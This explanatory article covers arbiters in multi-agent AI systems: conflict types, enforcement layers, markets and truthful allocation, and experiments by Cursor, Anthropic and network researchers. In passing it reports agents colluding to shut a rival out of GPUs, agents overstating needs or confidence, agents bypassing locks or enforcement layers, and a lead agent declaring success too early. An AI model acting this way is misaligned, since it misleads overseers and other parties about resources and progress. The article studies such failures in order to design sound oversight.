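# Arbiters for AI agents: how a governing layer settles conflicts and divides resources, and how it fails

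## What an arbiter is and what it has to settle

In a system of several AI agents, an arbiter is a layer with the authority to settle conflicts among the agents, enforce their shared rules, or divide the resources they all use. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, starting jobs on computers, changing network settings or spending money, often without a person approving each step. Many current agents run on large language models, but simpler rule-following programs count too. An agent working alone needs no arbiter, but when several work on the same things, their combined actions can still cause problems even if each agent does its own job correctly.

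### Three disputes

A program looks up prices in a database. One coding agent makes it faster by adding a cache, a store of recently read prices, and edits the existing update function to clear the cached copy whenever it changes a price. Another agent, starting from the same code at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a warning. Then someone uses the bulk function to cut a price from 100 to 80, and the program keeps returning 100. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) uses this example to introduce failures that appear only when two correct changes are combined. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) describes a more direct conflict over an interface, the agreed form in which one piece of code calls another. One agent adds a required input to a function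 while another writes a new call to it in the old form.

How often this happens is unclear. Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks around real functions from Django, a widely used web framework, and scripted a change to an interface that the agent's code had to use. When the agent couldn't see that change, its code failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. Giving it an accurate message about the change recovered 89 of the 108 runs. But when they tested 417 pairs of real changes that Django had already accepted, only one of 834 runs showed the failure. Neither figure gives the rate among agents working in parallel without review, because the first test used scripted changes and human reviewers had probably made the changes in the second compatible before accepting them.

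Agents also compete for computing time. Firms that rent time on the same cluster may each send an agent to get as much as it can at the lowest price. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents competed for a limited supply of GPUs, the processors that run most AI workloads, and could pay a fee for guaranteed priority. In one logged decision, agent A worked out that eight cheap hours would remain after agent C finished its first phase, and that agent B would get none if C took four and A took the other four. A planned to help C on those terms.

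The third dispute comes from mobile phone networks, where automated functions adjust antennas and radio capacity all day. One function tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature undoes the gain. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, treat this as the textbook case of two actions that look harmless on paper but conflict in the running system. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, produced a similar conflict on a running 5G software stack with a simulated radio link. One agent protected a delay limit for one class of traffic by enlarging that class's share of capacity. Another treated the resulting unused capacity as waste and cut the total. Delay rose, the first agent responded, and the cycle repeated. Neither agent could observe the other. The total never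 changed when either agent ran alone, but with both running, it changed again under a second burst of load in three of five repetitions. The test was small, but it isolates the interaction as the cause.

### Agents, owners and conflicts

An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Janz and colleagues define an agent as something that pursues the goals its owner gives it by reasoning from what it observes and then either acting on the network, other components or other agents, or reporting to them. They add that acting, rather than reasoning, exposes an agent to conflict. Two agents that only write reports can disagree without harm until an agent that acts relies on one of the reports.

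An arbiter can assume less when the agents have different owners. The two coding agents probably have one owner, who can say which change matters more and has no reason to mislead the arbiter. The agents bidding for processors may have three owners with no common ranking of their needs, and each owner gains if its own need looks urgent.

Agents conflict when their actions or goals are incompatible. Sharing control of a setting does not by itself create a conflict. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) describes two agents that both control the capacity of a radio cell. One requests more capacity when data throughput falls below its target, and the other requests less when throughput rises above its own. If those thresholds are 50 and 60 megabits per second respectively, neither agent requests a change while throughput is between them, so the two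 can share control. If the thresholds are swapped, the agents make opposing requests at 55, and no rate satisfies both. The paper's method gives one agent priority only in the second case.

The price program shows that actions can conflict even when goals do not. A bulk update that also cleared the cache would have satisfied both coding agents, but they lacked information. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists partial information as a recurring cause of conflict, along with misaligned goals, competition for resources, divided authority and bad timing. An arbiter that treats every conflict as a contest will sometimes rule against one agent when it only needed to pass on a message. This is one reason the type of conflict matters when choosing a method.

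### Ruling, enforcing, allocating

An arbiter can do three jobs, and many systems combine them.

An arbiter rules by deciding which action stands. In the 5G experiment, Natanzi and Tang placed a small arbiter called AURA on the only path by which agents could change the network. Agents had to propose each change and declare its effect. AURA admitted a proposal only if the result stayed within fixed limits, nobody had altered the same setting too recently, and the change was large enough to matter. When proposals conflicted, AURA followed a fixed order of priority, with service guarantees first, then throughput, then energy saving. When it rejected a proposal, it reported the failed condition to the agent. The recurring swings in shared capacity shrank from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, in a cell with 51 of them, and the shortfall in the other class's throughput fell from 40–55% to 0.3%. However,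 delay for the protected class, which the delay agent was meant to improve, was no better than before.

Enforcing means making rulings and rules hold. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a layer for coding agents in which each agent declares which parts of the code it intends to change before it writes anything. The layer then admits the plan, makes it wait or rejects it. In strict mode, agents have no direct access to the files, and a trusted intermediary does the writing and refuses any change outside the admitted plan. The guarantee is weaker where an agent can write to the disk itself, because the agent can bypass the layer. In a test on six pairs of tasks, all six passed when the layer made every pair take turns, four passed when agents worked one after the other without the layer, and two passed when agents worked in parallel with no arbiter. Six pairs are too few to tell how much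 the layer contributed beyond taking turns.

Allocating means dividing scarce resources. The platform in *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment with AI agents doing machine-learning research, let ten agents share 64 GPUs, with up to 16 each. Giving each agent its own 16 would have taken 160. The platform counted every GPU-hour and every call to a language model against the agent's budget, and it stopped jobs that broke the limits. It therefore handled both allocation and enforcement, and the allocation depended on the enforcement because agents can exceed a budget that nobody enforces.

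All three jobs give an arbiter power over the agents and, through them, over their owners. That power makes capture possible, where the arbiter serves one party or its own operator instead of its purpose.

### Orchestrators, monitors and central controllers

An orchestrator splits a large job into tasks, chooses an agent for each and collects the results. It may prevent conflicts by dividing the work well, but its main decision is who does what, and it makes that decision whether or not anyone disagrees. The terms "orchestrator" and "arbiter" overlap in practice. *Multi Agent Collaboration with Strands*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an "Arbiter pattern" that is an orchestrator. A language model breaks an incoming request into sub-tasks, routes them to suitable agents and, where no suitable agent exists, asks a "fabricator" agent to write one. AWS's *Focus area 2*, a guidance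 page on combining agents, describes a "neutral authority" that is closer to an arbiter. It sends regulated tasks only to agents that meet identity and policy requirements, while other agents deal with one another directly.

A monitor watches and reports. A person or an arbiter may act on its evidence, but the monitor has no authority over the outcome. *RSI Arena* had a public livestream for monitoring each agent's actions and spending. The platform could also stop a job, which was enforcement.

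A central controller plans every agent's actions, including those that nobody disputes. The difference between a controller and an arbiter is a matter of degree, and some designs are close to the border. In *xTRUCE*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a layer for radio networks in which agents submit performance targets, such as a data rate or an energy level, instead of proposing actions. The layer computes the action itself in every control cycle and never breaks physical limits or the operator's rules. If the targets cannot all be met, it relaxes them in the operator's order of priority and sends back a certificate stating which targets fell short and why. In AURA, by contrast, the agents choose their own actions and the arbiter can only admit or refuse them. xTRUCE can guarantee more about the final action, but it needs a model of how each action affects each target, which AURA does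 not. A mediator can hold similar power, but only over agents that choose to hand it their decisions.

### The AWS arbiter pattern

AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* describes a simple present-day example of an arbiter. A billing agent and a forecasting agent, for instance, might both need exclusive use of a database at midnight.

1. One of the agents requests arbitration by publishing an event to a message channel. The arbiter subscribes to that channel and is idle until such a request arrives.
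2. The arbiter reads the relevant policy from a configuration store, separate from its own code. AWS suggests priority rules for contested resources, confidence scores for contradictory decisions, and instructions to roll back an action that has violated a constraint.
3. It applies the policy, say billing before forecasting, and publishes the ruling to the agents concerned.
4. If no policy settles the case, the arbiter sends it to a person through a notification or a support ticket. This is escalation.

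Keeping policies outside the arbiter lets an operator correct a bad rule without redeploying the software. Staying idle between conflicts keeps the arbiter from becoming a bottleneck. AWS lists two opposite mistakes: routing every interaction through the arbiter, and leaving agents to sort out everything among themselves, which it associates with deadlock, where each agent waits for another and none proceeds. The maturity scale in AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* starts with agents that collide directly, moves to a central arbiter for critical conflicts, and ends with an arbiter that responds only to events. AWS also advises operators to track how often conflicts occur, how long rulings take, how many cases go to people, and which pairs of agents clash most, since those pairs may need a redesign more than further rulings.

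These pages give design advice without measurements. The arbiter they describe acts only when an agent asks, so it misses conflicts that no agent has detected. Neither coding agent in the price example had detected a problem, and neither radio agent had any information about the other, so none of them would have asked. AURA catches the radio conflict because every change has to pass through it. The AWS steps also end with a published ruling, so an operator who wants to force agents to follow it has to add a way to do that.

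### Before language models

Researchers worked on most of this decades before language-model agents existed. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) had networked computers divide work by tendering. A machine with a task announces it, along with eligibility conditions and a deadline. Idle machines compare the announcements and bid on the ones that suit them, and the announcer awards the contract. In Smith's example, machines with processing power but no sensors look for sensors spread well across an area, while each sensor looks for the nearest processor. Any machine can award one contract and carry out another, so no central authority allocates the work. Smith could ignore dishonesty because the machines were all cooperating on one task.

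In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how mobile robots with different programmers could share a building. A single programmer could plan every movement, but would have to replan whenever a robot arrived or left. Unconstrained robots could appeal to a central arbiter whenever they were about to collide, but the arbiter "may be deluged by pleas". Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are rules that every programmer accepts in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path. They argued that good laws would leave an arbiter fewer cases to settle, without rejecting the use of arbiters.

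A law can also restrict agents too much. Their simplest traffic law sends every robot round the same snaking loop through the whole grid. It prevents all collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares the loop has 10,000 steps, and a robot may have to go round nearly all of it to reach a neighbouring square. A subtler law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays out one-way streets with first-come priority at junctions and allows far shorter routes. The general problem of finding such laws automatically is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The approach also assumed that agents would obey, and Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that when each agent has a different designer, following some laws might be irrational.

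*Law-Governed Interaction*, by Minsky and Ungureanu, addresses enforcement using the example of a database that many programs query. A regulator gives each program a budget, each query uses one unit, and programs may give units to one another. A central coordinator could check every query, but it would become a bottleneck, and its failure would stop every program. Minsky and Ungureanu instead put a trusted controller beside each agent. All controllers carry the same law, and each computes a "ruling" for every message using only that message and its own agent's record. This works for the budget rule because a controller can tell whether a query is allowed without knowing any other program's balance. The design is aimed at accidental violations, and Minsky and Ungureanu treated malicious ones as a separate security problem.

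Electronic institutions separated the rules of interaction from the agents' inner workings. An institution defines roles, permitted messages and the steps from one stage of an interaction to the next. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces these institutions to work by Esteva in 2001, and a later system, AMELI, ran them as live software. In telecoms, conflicts among automated control functions first came to light in the daily operation of 4G networks, when functions with different targets changed the same parameter in turn, according to *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). That survey of 106 papers finds little work on checking whether a resolution helped after it was made.

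### Equilibrium, welfare and truthfulness

Three terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, recur in arguments about arbiters.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. For example, when two robots meet in a corridor, they pass safely if both keep right. If one switches to the left, they crash, so both keeping right is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium. A law or an arbiter only has to pick one of the two, and each robot then has its own reason to comply.

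Agents may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Natanzi and Tang's radio agents had an equilibrium at which both constraints would just hold, but each agent acted on old measurements and kept making changes after it had changed enough. If an agent moves in steps of size δ, acts every T seconds and sees the effect only after τ seconds, it overshoots by at least δ × ⌈τ/T⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With steps of 2 blocks and a delay of three periods, the overshoot is at least 6 blocks. When each agent's reaction also amplifies the other's, the system circles the equilibrium and never settles. AURA makes agents wait longer than the delay between changes to the same setting, so every change it admits is based on fresh measurements. Natanzi and Tang sketch a proof that the changes then stop at a point that respects all the limits, but they don't claim that it is the best such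 point.

"Best" usually means highest welfare, the sum of the values that all agents get from an outcome. If an hour on a processor is worth 10 to agent A and 6 to agent B, welfare is 10 if A gets the hour and 6 if B does. Welfare doesn't depend on how the value is divided among agents, so an outcome worth 10 to A and nothing to B has the same welfare as one worth 5 to each.

To maximise welfare, an arbiter has to know the agents' values, and usually it can only ask. A rule is truthful if no agent gains by misreporting what it wants or knows. If the hour goes to the highest bidder, who pays its own bid, A does better to bid 7 than its true value of 10, so the rule is not truthful. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, A bids 10, wins and pays 6. Bidding 20 would change nothing, and bidding 5 would lose A an hour worth 10 that it could have had for 6. If B bid 12, it would win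 but pay 10 for something worth 6. Neither agent gains by misreporting, so this rule is truthful. *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a rule modelled on this one to settle contention for computing resources in a 5G network. The AWS pattern would not be truthful if agents supplied their own confidence scores, since an agent could win by overstating its confidence.

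Truthfulness matters most where no authority can see or command everything. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) deals with a case where nobody can allocate centrally across two domains, so coordination has to happen through prices. Janz and colleagues report that if services depend on one another in a simple, tree-like way, a market provably achieves the same welfare as a fully informed planner, and no agent profits by misstating its values. If the dependencies are more tangled, prices may never settle. The result covers only a single round of trading, so an agent that trades repeatedly may still gain by lying.

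## Deciding whether a system needs an arbiter

An arbiter adds delay and a new point of failure, so a designer should first check whether something simpler would work. The table lists the options roughly in the order to try them, from least to most centralized. Human oversight comes last because it can replace any of the others or sit above them.

| Option | Information needed | Incentive to lie | Speed | Cost of one failure |
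|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the agents | What each task will touch | Agents may overstate their needs when someone sets the shares | No waiting during the work | One agent's work, or a hidden clash that appears when the work is combined |
| Negotiation or self-made rules | Each agent's own needs, and some of the others' | Strong between rival owners | Several rounds of messages | No deal, or a bad one |
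| Market | What the resource is worth to each agent | Depends on the pricing rule | Fast if prices settle | A wrong price misleads every buyer |
| Arbiter | The disputed actions and a rule for ranking them | Strong for any claim the arbiter can't check | Fast for rare disputes, slow if every action queues | A wrong ruling, or a halt to everything that needs one |
| Central controller | Every agent's situation and how all actions interact | Strong, and more decisions depend on agents' reports | Slow if plans change often | All agents stop or follow the same bad plan |
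| Human oversight | Enough of the case to judge it | Agents may present a case selectively | Often minutes to days | A missed error or a backlog |

### Keeping agents apart

Developers often give each coding agent its own copy of the files. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, argues that this isn't enough, because the agents can still rely on incompatible interfaces or run tests against the same database. The caching failure in the price program was of this kind. Hall recommends giving one task ownership of each interface and starting dependent work only after the new form is agreed. If the work has to run in parallel, the team can freeze the interface first and have both agents build against the same test. Each agent should also get its own database and test data where practical. For code that several tasks need to edit, Hall suggests a short lease, which is a visible record of who is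 editing the code and when they expect to finish. Hall offers no measurements, but most of these steps take little effort to try.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows what separation can and can't do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message one another. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git rejected the second claim, and that agent chose another task.

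This worked while there were hundreds of unrelated failing tests to fix. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively one huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini divided the task by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler, so that agents met different bugs in different files. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor.

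Separation can waste capacity, though, as it would have in *RSI Arena* if each agent had its own GPUs. Some things also can't be split, such as the tilt of a single antenna.

### File locks and agents of equal rank

Agents that share something can try to coordinate without anyone in charge. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried this on a large software project. As Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to write to the file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, with most of their time spent waiting. Some agents did not release the lock, failed while holding it, or wrote to the file without it.

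Carlini's agents probably avoided this because each task had its own file, so a second claim failed at once and no agent had to wait. Cursor moved in the same direction by letting its agents read the shared state freely and rejecting a write only if the state had changed since the agent last read it. That was more robust, but agents then chose small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the hard parts. An arbiter wouldn't have fixed this, because the agents weren't in dispute. They needed an orchestrator, and Cursor introduced planners that create tasks and workers that carry them out. With this design, hundreds of agents spent about a week writing over a million lines of a web browser. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

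Cursor also found that preventing every error could slow work more than repairing errors later. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when the system required fully correct code before every commit, or saved change, a single typo could stall everything. Many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor then accepted a small, steady error rate, with a final clean-up before release. This suits a draft program, where a bad edit is easy to undo, but not agents that spend money or change a live phone network.

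### What coordination costs a cooperative team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. They used nine models from three companies and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same.

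In an independent team, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without checking them. Agents in a decentralised team debated until they agreed. A centralised team had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its agents could message each other directly. Overhead is the number of extra reasoning turns compared with a single agent.

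| Design | Overhead | Average success rate | "Trace-level" error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

On average, even the best kind of team barely beat a single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, agents could study regulation, company filings and operations in parallel, and centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. One team used separate agents to look up a recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

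Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, because the statistical evidence for it weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for using only six benchmarks. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available, and newer models will pass the threshold on more tasks.

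The latest version of the study defines the factors in the table's last column, including 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, as estimates of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They don't count wrong answers, although people often quote them as evidence that independent teams multiply errors and that central coordination contains them. When Kim and colleagues compare wrong answers by dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. The trace-level factor also had no significant effect on performance by itself once the analysis accounted for the other coordination measures (p = 0.658). Central checking may well catch mistakes, but these factors are weak grounds for adding an arbiter.

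The results also don't carry over to agents with rival owners. Every team in the study had one shared goal, so no agent gained by misleading the orchestrator or the other agents. Debate can bring out the best answer when agents cooperate, but between rivals it becomes a negotiation in which each may hide what it knows. An orchestrator that catches an arithmetic slip may be unable to tell when an agent exaggerates how urgently it needs a processor. Rival owners may also disagree about which outcome is correct, which changes the measure of success. And the study didn't test an arbiter that rules on conflicts, since the orchestrators in its centralised teams assigned work.

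### Agents that drain a shared pool

A shared pool is a resource that many can draw on and deplete through overuse. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each managed a simulated electricity user with its own battery and access to a shared reserve. After using its own daytime surplus, each agent was 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, so together they needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve.

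The reserve refilled by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round, where *S* is the energy in it, *K* its capacity and *r* the refill rate. It refilled fastest when half full, gaining *rK*/4. With a capacity of 60 kWh and *r* = 0.917, it could regain up to 13.75 kWh per round, more than the agents needed. With *r* = 0.611, it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, but agents could still protect the reserve by switching off flexible demand or contributing some of their daytime surplus.

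The prompt told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents couldn't communicate or make rules. Groups built on GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when the maximum refill at least matched their demand. At the lowest refill rate, the average reserve fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7 of 24, and the agents then had to buy more energy from the grid.

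Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked whether the depletion was avoidable by calculating what other decision-makers would have done. A planner acting for all four users kept the reserve healthy. So did four purely self-interested users who each valued service in the next round at 95% of service in the current one, but at 90% they drained it. The agents behaved more like the less patient users, so conflicting interests alone don't explain the depletion. If short-sightedness is the main problem, a fixed limit on withdrawals might solve it without anyone ruling on disputes. The experiment didn't test a limit or an arbiter, so it shows only the risk of having neither.

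### Agents that write their own rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm tested whether agents could make such rules themselves. Five agents shared a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. After each harvest, the remaining fish doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. A lake with capacity for 100 fish could supply 50 per round indefinitely, well above the 35 the agents needed. In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, so the lake could sustain a harvest of only 28 per round, enough for four agents.

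After each harvest, agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. The system tested each law on a copy of the lake and put valid ones to a majority vote. Laws that passed stayed in force and could limit catches, impose penalties, share out savings or remove a member.

When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups with self-rule lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. Rehm calls groups that lasted this way intact, even if they had voted to remove a member. The difference might be due to chance, because it was no longer significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Under fatal scarcity, self-rule raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%, or one run in 40.

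The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced demand, but they rarely passed them. Across all the self-governed runs in the main comparison, 16.9% of proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those proposals passed. In a separate test, agents approved a removal law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred to a later round. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore influence the result, even if the agents write every law.

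Giving groups more resources helped more than giving one agent more authority. When Rehm let one agent pass laws without a vote, 15.0% of groups stayed intact under fatal scarcity, which was not a significant improvement. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised the share to 27.5%. The agent with special powers was one of the five who needed fish, so the experiment didn't test a neutral arbiter. The platform also carried out every law that passed, so agents elsewhere who write their own rules might still need a layer to enforce them.

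### Coordination without a broker

The strongest reason to avoid a shared arbiter is the power it would hold. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools that let agents make and enforce agreements directly, which Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026) calls "unbrokered" coordination. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) warns that without such tools, agents from different owners will probably meet on shared platforms that control identity, rules and fees. As those platforms grow, more of people's private dealings pass through a few operators that can see everything.

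ARIA also expects direct agreements to make very small deals worthwhile. Two pence of pollution is too little to justify drafting a contract, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or lets residents breathe the fumes. A delivery vehicle's agent could instead pay the residents' agents for each trip.

This works only if an agent can bind itself to a promise in a way others can check. ARIA's example is a lender that receives someone's financial history and later proves it has deleted the data. The proof might come from cryptography or from secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that can provide evidence of what it has run. If the agreement makes cheating impossible or easy to detect, the parties have less need for an arbiter to investigate afterwards. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today, though its guarantees are weaker, but considers the more advanced cryptography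 still impractical for many uses.

These tools are at an early stage. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, agents still cannot coordinate securely when the stakes are high and the parties don't trust each other. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA-funded project on whether such agents can design, negotiate and follow their own agreements.

Even with better tools, some disputes would remain. An agreement binds only those who join it, so two agents that promise to spare a shared pool can't stop a third from draining it. Cryptography can prove that a program ran or a payment arrived, but not that a piece of writing was good enough to deserve the payment. In the street example, someone also has to decide which residents get a say and whether they have a right to clean air.

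Markets suit resources that agents can divide and pay for, such as processor time, because each agent needs to know only what the resource is worth to itself. But someone still has to enforce the budgets and make sure that buyers get what they paid for. An agent whose owner has more money can also outbid one with a more important use, and a price can't determine which of two incompatible edits is correct.

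### Choosing between an arbiter, a controller and people

Cursor's experience suggests that an arbiter should handle only the conflicts that need it. An early version of the browser system had an "integrator" agent that checked all work and dealt with conflicts before merging. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their work through it. Cursor removed it because workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

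That changed at higher speed. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes a new system that peaked at about 1,000 commits a second, up from about 1,000 an hour. Workers that ran into a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor therefore added a neutral agent that resolves the conflict for all parties when edits collide. Unlike the integrator, it doesn't have to approve undisputed work.

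Cursor then had the old and new systems rebuild a database program from its manual, both using the model Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old system within two hours, after more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Besides adding the neutral agent, the new system stopped planners from deciding the same question twice and split up files that too many agents were editing. In the old run, 1,173 agents had touched the most contested file, which accounted for 7,771 conflicts. Most of the improvement probably came from these preventive changes, because the neutral agent acts only after a collision. Cursor didn't test the neutral agent separately, so its contribution is unknown.

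A central controller makes sense when almost every action affects the others and one owner can supply all the information, but it can become overloaded. Cursor at one stage had a single lead agent plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. The agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare success too early. Cursor replaced it with a main planner that could hand whole areas to other planners.

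The harm from an arbiter's failure also depends on its position in the system. AURA controls the only path to the radio network, so if it stops, no agent can change anything. If the AWS arbiter stops, undisputed work continues, but disputes go unresolved.

People already act as arbiters in many systems. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human intervention gives owners direct control and works well for rare, high-stakes decisions, but it is hard to sustain as agents get faster. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how human checking became the bottleneck as the company's agents produced more code. OpenAI moved almost all review to other agents and made human review optional. A designer who relies on people should estimate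 how many cases will reach them, because an overloaded reviewer may start approving cases without checking them properly.

### A decision procedure

1. Try a single agent first. Add more only if the task divides into parts that can run in parallel, or if the agents belong to different owners anyway.
2. List everything that more than one agent can change or use up, including interfaces and test databases. Separate what can be separated at a reasonable cost, and put dependent tasks in sequence.
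3. If the agents have one owner and mistakes are cheap to undo, let them work in parallel. Reject writes based on out-of-date information, test the combined result and repair what fails. Many coding projects can stop here.
4. If the owners differ, look for an agreement that includes everyone affected and that the parties can check. For a scarce resource that can be divided and priced, such as processor time, consider a market. For a shared pool, try a fixed limit on use. Each of these may still need an enforcer.
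5. Add an arbiter if serious conflicts remain. Let it act only on disputes if agents can recognise them. If they can't, every relevant change has to pass through it.
6. Use a central controller only if almost every action depends on the others, and one owner has both the information and a reliable model of the effects.
7. Send people the rare cases where a mistake would be costly or the rules give no answer. If too many cases reach them, return to step 2 and remove the causes.

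## Matching the method of resolution to the conflict

An arbiter that settles every dispute by rank will settle some of them badly. If two agents want to write to the same file, the arbiter only has to decide which goes first. If one agent needs speed and the other needs to save money, a compromise may serve both better than ruling for one of them. A designer should find out what types of conflict a system produces before choosing how its arbiter will settle them.

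### Five types of conflict

Janz and colleagues divide conflicts in network management into five types. These are a useful starting point because they need different remedies, though the June 2026 paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document and not a standard, and expires on 12 December 2026.

A hard contradiction is a pair of demands that cannot both be met. For example, one agent is instructed to keep a radio cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second (Mbps), and another is instructed to keep it above 8 Mbps. No schedule or extra equipment can resolve this, so the arbiter has to refuse one demand or send it back to its owner.

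In a soft contradiction, meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet, but the two may still be compatible. For example, one agent needs a minimum bandwidth, and another has to keep costs under a ceiling. More bandwidth usually costs more, but often nobody knows in advance whether both requirements can be met. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type in operation. It includes competition for a limited resource and trade-offs between goals, such as coverage and energy use.

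An ordering conflict arises when the result depends on which agent acts first. If one agent raises a price of 100 by 10% and another adds 5, the price ends at 115 if the 10% increase comes first and 115.5 if it comes second. If both read the old price before either writes, the later write erases the earlier one. The remedy is to make the agents take turns in a fixed order.

In a conflict of effect, agents act on different things, but one agent's action undoes or weakens the effect of another's. The antenna tilt and the power-saving feature are a simple case. Janz and colleagues also describe a slower one. An operator raises the capacity of one slice, a share of the network reserved for one kind of traffic. Within a fraction of a second, a radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring slice. A second function, which reroutes traffic behind the radio link, needs seconds to minutes to adjust,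 while a third is already admitting users up to the new limit. Until everything settles, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target, even though every function is working correctly.

The last type is a conflict with a standing rule, such as a setting someone entered by hand years ago. No agent represents the rule, so there is no agent to bargain with. The arbiter can give the rule precedence, or an operator can restate it as a goal that the arbiter weighs against other goals.

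### Conflicts that inspection misses

Janz and colleagues argue that the choice of method often depends less on a conflict's type than on whether inspection can reveal it. An arbiter can compare two data-rate limits before anyone acts. It can't find the slice problem by reading requests, because no single request contains a mistake and the harm comes from the functions adjusting at different speeds. Soft contradictions and conflicts of effect mostly appear only when the system tries to meet all the goals at once. A checker that reads plans in advance will therefore miss many of the conflicts most common in operation.

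How badly two agents conflict can also depend on the conditions they work in. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) simulated a mobile network in which one program set transmission power and another assigned blocks of radio capacity to users. The programs conflicted when, for instance, the first put power into a block that the second had not assigned to anyone. Running both without coordination reduced performance by 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, but by 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving users, so a test under only the lighter conditions would have understated the problem.

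### Six methods

The table compares six methods. Its last column largely follows the matches that Janz and colleagues suggest. Auctions and prices are another option for a scarce resource that agents can pay for.

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Returns | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Competing actions and a ranking | Which action ranks highest | One action, with the others refused or postponed | Hard contradictions, ordering conflicts, standing rules |
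| Weighted utilities | Each agent's score for each option, and a weight per agent | The weighted total for each option | The option with the highest total | Trade-offs between goals |
| Negotiation | Offers and counter-offers | What each agent can concede | An agreement, or none | Trade-offs where agents keep their needs private |
| Argumentation | Arguments, and which defeats which | Which arguments survive | A decision with reasons | Standing rules, and goals with no common scale |
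| Constraint optimisation | Each agent's possible choices and the costs of combining them | The cheapest combination | One choice per agent | Limited resources, ordering conflicts |
| Trial on a simulated copy | Candidate actions and a model of the system | The likely effects | A ranking, or a list of actions that pass | Conflicts of effect |

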